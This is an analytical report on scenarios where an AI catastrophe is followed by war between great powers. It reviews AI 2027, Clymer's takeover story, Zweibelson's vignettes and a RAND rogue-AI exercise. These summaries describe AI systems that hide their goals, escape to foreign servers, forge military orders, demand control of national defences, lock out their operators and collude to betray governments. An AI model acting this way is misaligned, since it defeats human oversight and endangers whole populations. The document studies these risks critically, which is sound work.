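# Scenarios in which an AI catastrophe is followed by war between great powers

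## What the scenarios claim and the terms they use

The scenarios in this report have two steps. First, artificial intelligence causes a disaster that kills millions of people or breaks the systems a large country runs on, but some governments survive with their armed forces intact. Then those governments go to war with each other because of the disaster. They blame one another for it, fear what it has done to their relative strength, or cannot agree on what to do about AI afterwards.

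Much writing on AI risk treats disaster and war separately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China carries three separate dangers: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI they have built. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a scheme for mapping such risks, derives war from rivalry over AI and allows any event to trigger it. The two-step scenario is narrower because the AI disaster itself triggers the war, so its proponents have to explain why people who have just lived through a disaster would go to war.

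### The terms

In these scenarios, a catastrophe is harm that kills millions of people or breaks the essential systems of at least one major state, but leaves some states able to act. A collapse of the American power grid that lasted all winter would qualify, even if it directly killed fewer than a million people. Some writers use a higher threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for events that kill at least 100 million people or do something comparably bad. That is probably too high for a discussion of war, because a great power could be frightened or angry enough to fight long before the death toll reached that level.

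A great power is a state that can project military force far beyond its own region, as the United States does with its fleets in the western Pacific. The other great powers relevant here are China and Russia. A surviving state is one whose government still controls its armed forces after the catastrophe. A country that had lost its capital would count if a successor president still commanded its missile submarines, but a country with an intact army would not count if no one controlled its generals.

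Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could, for example, both draft a merger agreement and design a vaccine trial to a professional standard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define AGI in much the same way and call it hypothetical. Usage varies. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term for a system that exceeds human ability and expects one within a decade, while Rendall and colleagues mention a few writers who think AGI is already here. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds any person at nearly all intellectual tasks.

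The first disaster may not require either of these. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. Suppose the operators revoke a system's access and find that it has already copied itself to rented servers in four countries. Bengio and colleagues keep the phrase for graver cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no agreement, even on whether control can ever come back once lost. They then plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence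 (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic impact as a stand-in for both. Three rough bands came out:

- "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

Of these, only the bounded kind could both wreck one country and leave others standing.

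Stix and colleagues found that in the defence sector, "loss of control" can also refer to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. A general could therefore misread an engineer's message that a system is out of control as a report of a hostile act.

A rogue AI is a system that acts without the authority of any state, company or person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times in 2025. Current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents under nobody's direction had spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, with no known motive. Rogue AI and loss of control overlap, but either can occur alone. If a technician unplugs a rogue system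 within a minute, there is no loss of control. Commanders who cannot recall a military system they deployed have lost control of it, but the system is not rogue, because a state authorised its mission.

### Four conditions

Every scenario of this kind needs four things to hold:

1. AI causes a catastrophe.
2. At least two great powers survive it and are able to fight.
3. The catastrophe gives them a motive for war, or sharpens one they already had.
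4. Whatever normally restrains them fails.

The list excludes wars that AI causes without a catastrophe in between, such as one that starts when a state bombs another's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence. It also excludes wars that follow a catastrophe but would have happened anyway, such as a war over Taiwan that breaks out two years after an AI-made pandemic for unrelated reasons.

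Preventive war, which a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later, is the clearest example of how a disaster might strengthen a motive for war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start one over AI, though they do not rule it out. They argue that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop an activity that looks harmless. Both reasons depend on there having been no catastrophe yet. After an AI catastrophe, few people would call the danger fiction, and a rival's data centres would no longer look harmless. Another of their doubts would remain, which is that an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme.

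A motive is still some way short of a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, make room for this in a model of how smaller wars might grow into great-power wars:

P = R(war) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation))

R(war) is the rate at which smaller wars occur. R(involvement) is how often great powers join them on opposite sides, R(escalation) is how often that creates pressure towards a wider war, and R(de-escalation) is how often somebody relieves the pressure in time. The last factor corresponds to the failure of restraint. Kempkey and colleagues found no Cold War proxy conflict that became a great-power war, and they attribute this to "successful, and sometimes barely successful, management" of a risk that was always high. The superpowers could talk to each other directly, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear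 red lines. They also had enough distance from their clients to hold them back or to deny involvement. An AI catastrophe might remove several of these restraints at once, for instance if the attack that blacked out a country also cut its communications with foreign governments.

### How large the catastrophe can be

The first disaster must leave survivors who can fight a war, but a small disaster would give them little reason to. Three cases show where the upper and lower limits on its size lie, and that neither is simply a number of deaths.

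The RAND exercise opened with a cyberattack in which an unidentified attacker turned autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against the public, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the United States. That death toll is far below a catastrophe, but the players agreed that if the attack came from China, it would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Uncertainty about whether more attacks would follow pushed them towards even more aggressive options. So the belief that a rival carried out an attack, and may do it again, can give a government a reason to escalate that the death toll alone does not. I put only modest weight on this because the exercise consisted of four two-hour discussions among people advising an imaginary American president. Those discussions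 are evidence of what officials might recommend, and weaker evidence of what a government would do.

A war that began this way would also fall outside the scenario, unless the attacks then cut off water and power for so long that the country collapsed.

Of the three cases, a pandemic that kills a third of a population fits the scenario best. It would kill more than 110 million people in the United States or more than 450 million in China, so either country alone would pass even the threshold in *Against racing to AGI*. Two thirds of the people would survive, probably with a government of some kind, and the disease would not damage their missiles. Such a state might be unable to feed and supply an army through a long campaign but still able to launch a nuclear strike within hours. It is therefore likely that some survivors could fight, though not certain, since soldiers may desert or be busy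 finding food and burying the dead. Whether they would have a motive to fight is more doubtful. A disease that struck every country equally would give none of them an advantage, and much would depend on where people thought it came from and who had a vaccine.

Extinction rules out a later war between great powers, except perhaps where it comes slowly enough for states to fight in the meantime. A disaster that kills no one could also rule out such a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence beyond human control might end up at the top of the international order. Great powers fight in a world with no authority above them. If an AI system had taken command of their armies, no states would survive in the sense these scenarios require, even with eight billion people alive.

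Sceptics of AI doom mostly dispute claims of human extinction. In ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses arguments about AI wiping out humanity as "sci-fi" that helps the laboratories recruit. A disaster that leaves survivors would require less capable AI, but these scenarios also depend on political decisions that lead to war afterwards.

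### Three causes of the first disaster

People might misuse an AI system, a system might fail by accident, or a system might pursue its own goals. The damage could look the same in each case, but survivors would have different parties to blame.

Misuse involves a person who intends harm. ABC News reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company acknowledged that such research could also help develop vaccines and treatments, which suggests that intent may be hard to prove. If a group did release an engineered virus, blame would fall on the group and any state that had funded or sheltered it, and survivors could treat the disaster as an attack.

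In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI system that runs an electricity grid might misread a faulty sensor and cut off power to half a country. The injured state would naturally blame negligence by the company and the government that let the system operate, and demand compensation, but only if it believed the outage was an accident.

The least familiar case is an AI system that pursues its own goals, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched its training but was wrong elsewhere. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might do harm as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources that people need. Nobody would have chosen that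 result, but a company would have built the system, and that company's home state would be the most obvious target for anger. Stix and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from malfunction because AI systems might still malfunction even if researchers learned to give them the right goals.

Real cases may fit more than one of these categories. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues take seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence might send copies of its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would be partly to blame for what followed, even if it did not understand what it had accepted.

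The players in the RAND exercise wanted a way to tell whether the attack was deliberate and who owned the attacking agents, because their response depended on the answers. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise against it. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition, and if a rogue AI was, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive.

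### Why a war afterwards would matter

A war after an AI catastrophe would kill more people, but the larger worry is that it could prevent humanity from recovering. Countries that have lost a third of their people can, in principle, rebuild with food, medicine and trade from places that suffered less. A nuclear war among the survivors would destroy many of those places. If a rogue AI caused the catastrophe and is still spreading, states would also be fighting each other when they need to work together to shut down networks.

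The moral difference between a recoverable and an unrecoverable disaster is large for anyone who gives weight to future generations. Both kill people, but an unrecoverable disaster also prevents whatever people would have gone on to do and become.

People have argued, but not shown, that war could lead to permanent ruin, and some who worry about AI make the argument cautiously. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats even nuclear war as unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by itself. Its concern is that war would make it much harder for countries and AI laboratories to coordinate, which would raise other risks, including the risk from AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) raises a similar concern, that rivalry over AI could make conflict more likely and draw resources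 away from work on other dangers to humanity's survival.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that rivalry can lead leaders to accept some chance of extinction rather than defeat. It cites President Kennedy, who reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Unlike Kennedy, the leaders in these scenarios would govern countries that were already damaged, which might make them more careful or might make them feel they had less to lose.

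## Published scenarios, sorted by whether catastrophe or war comes first

Writers who imagine both an AI catastrophe and a great-power war do not agree on which comes first. The order matters because it settles who is left to fight and what they would fight about. There are four possibilities:

1. Catastrophe, then war. This is the two-step scenario described above. For example, an AI-made pandemic kills a fifth of China's people, and Beijing attacks the United States because it blames an American laboratory.
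2. War, then catastrophe. States fight first, and the war leaves them too weak to stop an AI system that later turns on them.
3. A war between AI systems that is itself the catastrophe. Two countries' systems fight each other, and people suffer the damage.
4. War for fear of a catastrophe. A state attacks because it expects a rival's AI to ruin or dominate it, although that AI has not yet done so.

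Some stories contain more than one war, and some contain only plans for one.

### Two AGIs destroy each other

Zweibelson opens his article with a fictional history of 2026 to 2030 that ends in a war between AI systems. In late 2026, OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI. Other companies make similar advances, and Western governments begin to write rules, including one that forbids any AGI to harm a human of any nationality. In 2027, China announces its own AGI, apparently built by stealing and reverse-engineering American work, and the US government takes control of OpenAI's system under emergency powers.

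Over the next three years, societies with an AGI make about a century of scientific progress. Americans get better cancer treatments, great wealth and a defence that can disable any incoming missile. The two sides also prepare for war. The American AGI then urges the government to give it access to every defence system, arguing that nothing else can stop the Chinese AGI from destroying the free world.

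On 27 May 2030, the American AGI takes total control of national security and homeland defence. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI rates the threat at close to 100 percent and launches a worldwide response. The two systems destroy each other in a fight that people cannot see, and neither side is sure who won. Within hours, almost all advanced technology has stopped working. Nobody can rebuild it, and people return to living as they did in the seventeenth century.

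For this to happen, all of the following would have to be true:

- Two rival states each have an AGI, and neither system is strong enough to win outright.
- A government gives an AI system control of all its defences because the system insists on it.
- The other AGI treats the handover as the start of an attack and acts before any person can stop it.
- Both systems obey the rule against harming people directly, but are free to wreck the technology people depend on.
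- Nobody keeps enough working machinery or knowledge to repair the damage.

Zweibelson does not explain why a Chinese system would obey a rule against harm written by Western governments, though a copy of stolen American work might have inherited it. Even if the system obeyed it, the rule would protect very few people. Seventeenth-century technology fed well under a billion people, so most of the eight billion alive today would probably starve if the loss of technology lasted.

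The story depends most on the Chinese AGI's decision to fight. Zweibelson bases this on the idea of a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. He expects that a superintelligence would not tolerate a competitor, so if an AGI in a Berkeley laboratory learned that another was about to emerge in Beijing, it would try to eliminate its rival at all costs. But this is a poor policy against an opponent that can destroy you, and in the story both systems lost everything. Systems able to produce a century of science in three years might have foreseen that and made a deal. Fighting makes more sense if each system thought it would win by striking first, or if neither could trust the other to keep a bargain. Zweibelson doesn't say whether either was true.

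He ends the vignette before the survivors do anything to each other, and extending it into a great-power war would be hard. The survivors might well have a motive, since each country could blame the other's AGI. But a country without engines, radio or electricity cannot send an army across the Pacific, so neither would still be a great power. A single submarine with working missiles would change that, and it is doubtful that the fighting would disable every submarine.

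Zweibelson closes the article with another story, also set in 2030, in which great powers do suffer a shock and have to decide how to respond. In June, China announces its own AGI and moves to seize Taiwan. Almost overnight, 80 percent of Taiwanese people lose the will to resist. The other 20 percent appear to be people who rarely use computers or certain social media. In July, Russia, which has fallen far behind in AI, explodes four nuclear devices in orbit, claiming it was about to be attacked. Within two days, every satellite in low and middle orbits is gone and the world economy is in chaos.

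Everyone knows that Russia did it, but other governments cannot agree on military action and impose severe sanctions instead. In October, the United States and its NATO allies switch on a defence system run by AGI. Leaders of 27 countries promise that people will make all the major decisions. A week later, the system locks out its operators.

Russia attacks out of fear, and Zweibelson also gives a non-fictional argument for why states might do this. He thinks AGI may be the only emerging threat that some societies would accept as grounds for a nuclear first strike. A country on the verge of AGI may be vulnerable only until it can use the system, so a rival that waits could lose its last chance. He also discusses a RAND scenario in which many companies build AGI and copies spread widely, and suggests that threatened authoritarian governments might strike first to halt or delay its use. The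 doubts that Rendall and colleagues raised about preventive war apply here, since leaders would have to risk nuclear retaliation before they had seen what AGI can do.

### Wars that leaders consider in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of recent years, has two endings, and neither includes a war. It describes a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as their best guess about the future, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

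Leaders first discuss war in mid-2026, when members of the Chinese Communist Party ask whether a blockade or invasion of Taiwan could end the West's advantage in AI chips. In February 2027, China steals a copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

By August, AI speeds up research by a factor of 25 at OpenBrain and 10 at DeepCent. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. Any resulting war would be fought out of fear of a catastrophe, since no AI has killed anyone yet.

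In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a new system, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings, one for each decision.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China is three months behind. Its leader fears both American-backed regime change and an AI that nobody controls, so he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because the US is winning. During 2028, each country's AI persuades its own generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both militaries give their AIs more control.

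Kokotajlo and colleagues set up nearly the same confrontation as Zweibelson, with rival AI systems gaining control of two great powers' weapons. But their systems make a deal, because "they didn't want to have to fight each other". In 2029, the two systems propose a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single successor. It is supposedly loyal to both countries but is actually loyal to the two AIs. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones then hunt down the few survivors, including sailors on submarines, who would have been among the people best equipped to fight a war afterwards.

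These two stories differ on whether rival AI systems would fight or collude, which depends on whether the systems could make a binding deal. In *AI 2027*, they jointly design the successor and its hardware so that neither has to trust the other. Zweibelson's systems have only 12 hours to arrange anything similar. If a binding deal is possible, a war between AI systems looks less likely, but people might be no safer, since the systems could settle their differences at our expense. There is little evidence either way, because nobody has built systems like these and put them in charge of rival armies.

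In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and trains systems whose reasoning people can read. To protect America's lead, the government closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. China fears America's lead will become insurmountable. In December 2027, it seeks a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss ways to check compliance, but neither government trusts the other and they reach no agreement.

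In February 2028, a new American AI system gives the president three options: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race until the United States can crush China, or compromise. The system warns that racing could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one. The president chooses to race anyway, hoping that China will not fight and that, if it does, the two sides can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

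The American and Chinese AI systems avert the war in July 2028 by negotiating a treaty that gives both governments practically everything they want. China's leaders do not know that their system has betrayed them. In 2030, it helps overthrow them in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms under American control.

Peace in this ending therefore depends on China's leaders not discovering the betrayal. If they had discovered it before the treaty's new chips were in place, they would have had a stronger reason to attack than at any earlier point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the project but considers only the race ending realistic, and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, the ending that leaves the great powers intact is the less likely one.

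Kokotajlo's team has since published a follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe it as what the team thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team wants all the major powers to join such a deal, and wants AI companies to disclose everything except the trained models so that outsiders can check. Because the scenario is a recommendation for avoiding disaster, it does not fit any of the four orders.

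### An AI provokes a war before it releases a plague

War comes before catastrophe in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a 2025 story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. A fictional company, OpenEye, builds a system called U3 that hides its real goals. U3 takes over the company's data centres and gets copies of itself into Russia, China and Israel. It also develops lethal pathogens in laboratories whose staff believe they are looking for medicines.

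U3 could release the pathogens as soon as they are ready. It waits because some armed forces would survive, such as submarine crews and pilots in shelters, and could bomb its factories before they were producing much. It therefore arranges for the United States and China to use up their weapons on each other first. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two states.

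U3, the third party here, works by deception. It plants evidence that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan within three months, and tells Chinese leaders that the United States is planning to strike their AI supply chains. An American naval officer near Taiwan then receives a forged order to attack a Chinese base, and approves the strike. The president is surprised by the attack but does not want to admit a mistake to voters. He tells members of Congress that war was probably coming anyway, and they authorise it.

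The two countries bombard each other for two weeks and use up most of their long-range conventional missiles. U3 had hoped for a nuclear war but does not get one, because security officials on both sides find the war's origins suspicious. U3 then releases the pathogens.

The story's dates are inconsistent. The forged order comes in July 2026, but the outbreak, supposedly two weeks into the war, comes in June. The sequence is still clear. Both months have now passed without a war or a plague, which counts against the speed of Clymer's story more than against its logic. He presented it as his "worst nightmare", not as a prediction, and says his guesses about how such a takeover would unfold are probably far off.

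Even U3 needs people to cooperate unknowingly. Its forgeries succeed partly because they fit what each government already sees, such as an American military build-up in the Pacific. The president could have told Beijing that the strike was a mistake. A government that checked surprising intelligence and could admit an error would be much harder to push into war, whoever forged the order.

After the catastrophe in Clymer's story, the United States and China, which were at war days earlier, make an emergency treaty because they now face a common enemy. When a fifth of the world's people are dead, U3 offers vaccines and resistant crops to any government that surrenders. The United States and China ignore the offer, but Russia accepts, and U3 takes control of its government. American and Chinese forces then launch nuclear missiles at Russian cities. By January 2027, only 3 percent of the world's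 people are alive, and no states remain.

This nuclear attack is close to a catastrophe-first war. After an AI system causes a catastrophe, two great powers that still command their forces attack the territory of a third, Russia, in response. But Russia's government no longer controls its armed forces, so it does not count as a surviving state. Clymer also describes the attackers as fighting for the human race rather than for their own countries.

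With a small change, this scenario would have a catastrophe followed by a war between great powers. If Russia took the vaccines in return for sheltering U3's computers, and kept command of its own missiles, the United States and China would have a reason to attack a surviving state that could strike back. Their reason would be that Russia had saved its own people by helping the system that was killing everyone else, even if they did not blame Russia for the plague. In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies worry about a similar bargain, in which a rogue AI escapes and allies with a foreign adversary for protection.

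When U3 makes its offer, 20 percent of the world's people are dead, and 50 percent are expected to be dead two weeks later. At that rate, states would have only weeks or months left in which to fight each other.

### Cyberattacks that strain relations without a war

AI could also do widespread damage without either a takeover or a war. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop it.

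In the scenario "Plateau", AI progress stalls during 2026. Policymakers stop expecting AI to provide a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. That removes the usual reason for starting a war out of fear, because attacking a rival's data centres makes little sense if the AI inside them would not change the balance of power.

In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", AI progress picks up again, and an American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards. Criminal groups and lone hackers use it to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Relations between the major powers deteriorate, and governments often tolerate attacks on their rivals. Intruders then break into thousands of American servers and disguise where the stolen data is going. US authorities shut down the affected systems,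 which causes billions of dollars in further damage.

The governments respond by strengthening their defences. NATO and the European Union expand their cyber agencies, and the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the largest models. CFG's story ends with constant vigilance and distrust, but no war.

The most obvious reason is that the damage falls far short of a catastrophe. But scale can't be the only reason, because 26 deaths were enough for players in the RAND exercise to favour escalation if China was responsible. In CFG's story, many people launch the attacks and every country is hit, so governments have a harder time singling out one enemy.

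### Why these writers do not put a war last

None of these stories has an AI catastrophe followed by a war between surviving states. Four groups of writers are too few to show that such stories are rare, and a novelist or forum writer may well have written one. Still, there are reasons why people who write about AI risk might choose another order.

*AI 2027*'s race ending and Clymer's story are about AI systems taking over. An AI that can kill billions of people and evade every army can usually complete its takeover. Clymer writes that the ending already seemed clear to him once his system had the upper hand. A story in which great powers survive needs different but reasonable assumptions: a weaker AI, an AI that does not want control, or people who misuse a tool and then lose the means to continue.

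War is also more useful to the plot when it comes before the catastrophe. The threat of war explains why governments rush and ignore warnings, and an actual war explains how an AI gets past their armies. A war among survivors does not help explain how the AI escaped control, but an AI that needed time to build up its strength would still gain from setting the survivors against each other.

Another reason is that each added step makes a story less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that detailed claims are less likely to be true than vague ones, but he thinks specific possibilities are worth working through even when a particular one is unlikely. As an illustration, if a story has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening if the ones before it do, the whole story has about a 17 percent chance. Adding two more steps with the same odds, such as states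 surviving and then fighting, would lower that to about 8 percent. The steps after a catastrophe are also the hardest to estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than afterwards, and they compare guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

This argument counts more against any one detailed story of war after a catastrophe than against the general possibility of such a war, because many different stories could lead to it.

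Writers may also choose events that readers can still prevent. A government can slow a race or negotiate before a disaster, as Kokotajlo's team now recommends. Advice for leaders who have just lost millions of people is harder to give and may attract fewer readers.

So the lack of a war at the end of these stories is weak evidence that such a war is unlikely. The government responses that the writers imagine after a shock are slightly more informative. In Zweibelson's story governments impose sanctions on Russia, in CFG's they pass matching laws, and in Clymer's two enemies sign a treaty within days. The writers all apparently found it plausible that great powers would hold back or cooperate. The exception is the attack on Russia in Clymer's story, which happens because one government makes a deal with the AI and two others do not.

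| Scenario | Order of events | Cause | Who survives | Key premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zweibelson, opening vignette | War between AI systems that is itself the catastrophe | The Chinese AGI responds to the American AGI's takeover of US defences | People, at least at first, without modern technology | Rival AGIs fight instead of making a deal |
| Zweibelson, closing vignette | War for fear of a catastrophe, limited to one attack in orbit | Russia fears an attack as it falls behind in AI | States survive the attack, but an AI system then locks out its operators | A state that is falling behind strikes before it is too late |
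| *AI 2027*, race ending | Catastrophe without war; leaders consider war out of fear | Two AI systems collude against people | Nobody | Rival AI systems can make a binding deal |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | No war; China considers one out of fear | China fears a permanent American lead | Most people, but not China's government | China's leaders do not discover that their AI has betrayed them |
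| Clymer, US–China war | War, then catastrophe | U3 deceives both governments, then releases pathogens | 3 percent of people by January 2027, and no states | Both governments believe planted evidence |
| Clymer, attack on Russia | Close to catastrophe, then war | Russia surrenders to U3 in return for vaccines and crops | The same 3 percent | One government accepts the AI's terms and others refuse |
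| CFG, "Decentralised mayhem" | No war and no catastrophe | Criminals and hackers misuse a freely available model | All the major powers | The damage is limited and no single state is to blame |

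## Blaming the wrong state for what an AI did

In CFG's story, so many people launched cyberattacks that no government could single out an enemy. Evidence that seemed to point to one innocent rival would be more dangerous. Suppose the power fails across the eastern United States in January and stays off for weeks. Engineers find that AI agents entered the grid's control systems from servers in Shanghai. The agents had escaped from a laboratory months earlier and rented computers wherever they could, and China's government knew nothing about them. The American president doesn't know this and has to decide what to do about China.

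The argument that such a mistake could lead to war has four premises:

1. An AI causes great harm.
2. For a while, nobody can tell who or what was behind it.
3. Leaders suspect a rival state.
4. They retaliate before they learn the truth.

Attribution means working out who or what caused an attack or accident. Investigators need to know who built the AI system, who was running it, and whether anyone meant it to do what it did. The answers can involve different countries. For example, criminals in Russia might steal an American company's model and run it on rented servers in Shanghai.

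A small case from October 2026 shows how this can happen. According to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), investigators with roots in California reported a "fleet" of AI agents, linked to the Chinese company Tencent, seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division acknowledged some unintended browsing but said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from tests of other developers' models. If that is right, the investigators had traced the agents to the correct company without learning who built the models or whether anyone intended the behavior.

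The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a blackout does not force a president to retaliate within the hour. A country whose missile silos are about to be hit may lose the missiles if it waits, but a cyberattack on its power grid leaves its submarines intact, so the United States or China could still retaliate weeks later, once it knew more. Leaders might hurry anyway if they feared a second attack, if voters demanded a response, or if the attack had also disabled the radars and satellites that warn of incoming missiles.

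Few people have worked through these steps in detail. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios in which AI errors trigger a war are still lacking. He does expect AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly before a catastrophic one forces a rethink.

### Catalytic war

The idea that a third party could set two powers against each other long predates worries about AI. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, called this catalytic war. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed it as one of four ways a nuclear war might begin, along with accident, miscalculation and deliberate choice. The third party in his account was a country, either an ambitious one that hoped to rise once the superpowers had ruined each other or a desperate one. For example, India might try to draw in the United States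 if it were losing a war against China.

Strategists of the period had reason to worry about catalytic war, because they could not tell from an undersea missile launch whose submarine had fired. But few countries had missile submarines, and a country that tried to provoke a war between others this way would have risked destruction if anyone found out. Many people came to see catalytic war as far-fetched.

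James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, revived the idea in *Catalytic nuclear war in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He argues that AI and related technology make such a war easier to start. A small state or a terrorist group could provoke one without a missile by forging a video of a general ordering an attack, spreading false reports during a crisis, or interfering with launch-warning systems. There are also more nuclear-armed states than in Kahn's day, so there are more pairs of rivals to provoke.

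Kahn's and Johnson's third parties usually want the war, as U3 does in Clymer's story. A rogue AI might instead cause a blackout by taking over computers for its own use, with war as a side effect. This makes false blame less likely in one way, since the AI would not plant evidence against China. But investigators would also lose some of their usual clues. Terrorists often claim responsibility, and states usually attack in pursuit of a recognisable goal. An AI that wanted computing power might do neither, and a government looking for a motive could easily assume one based on its existing quarrel with a rival.

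### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency, the RAND exercise described earlier, is the most direct test of how officials might handle this uncertainty. RAND ran it over two months from spring 2025 and published the results in October. Smith and colleagues designed it for ten to 16 players, and the four groups had 11 to 14 each, for a total of 50. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, some very senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had only one official.

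In the first briefing, players learned about the attack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles and similar attacks around the world, but were not told who was responsible. In the second round, set one week later, they learned that rogue AI agents were responsible.

All four groups spent part of the first round debating who had done it. The main finding was that players saw the best responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI as mutually exclusive, so responding to the wrong one could make things worse. If the United States blamed China and sent its fleet towards the Taiwan Strait in the first week, then learned that a rogue AI was responsible, it would have to ask China for urgent help in the second. China would then be deciding whether to let American experts advise on shutting down its networks while American warships gathered off its coast. Conversely, a government that shared its defensive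 plans with China and then learned that China was the attacker would have helped its enemy.

Players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power stations and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. A government could take these steps while its investigators worked. Players in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China for dealing with rogue AI, set up by both countries before a crisis.

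Other requests could have made a mistaken war more likely. Players worried that China or another state would exploit the confusion, so they asked for military options to deter it. An innocent China could see those moves as preparation for an attack. In the second round, every group wanted to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. If the AI was running on computers in China, an American strike on it would also be an attack on China.

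The exercise supports the third premise better than the fourth. It shows that informed Americans, faced with an attack whose culprit is unknown, quickly consider China and would respond very differently if they believed China did it. Smith and colleagues do not count how many groups would have recommended force before the truth came out. The runs were also few, and RAND made small changes to the scenario between them.

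A more serious limitation is that every role was American. No team played China, so nobody could deny the attack, offer evidence, ask for help or put forces on alert. The organisers also supplied the correct answer after one week, and the players could trust it. In a real crisis, the president might receive conflicting assessments and never get a definite answer. RAND has discussed giving players a tool for rapid attribution in later runs, which would show whether better evidence makes them more cautious.

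### How much a server address should change a leader's mind

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how weak some evidence about the origin of an attack can be. Before seeing any technical evidence, an adviser thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a rival state launched the attack, 0.2 that terrorists did, and 0.3 that a rogue AI did. Investigators then find that the attack came from servers in the rival's territory.

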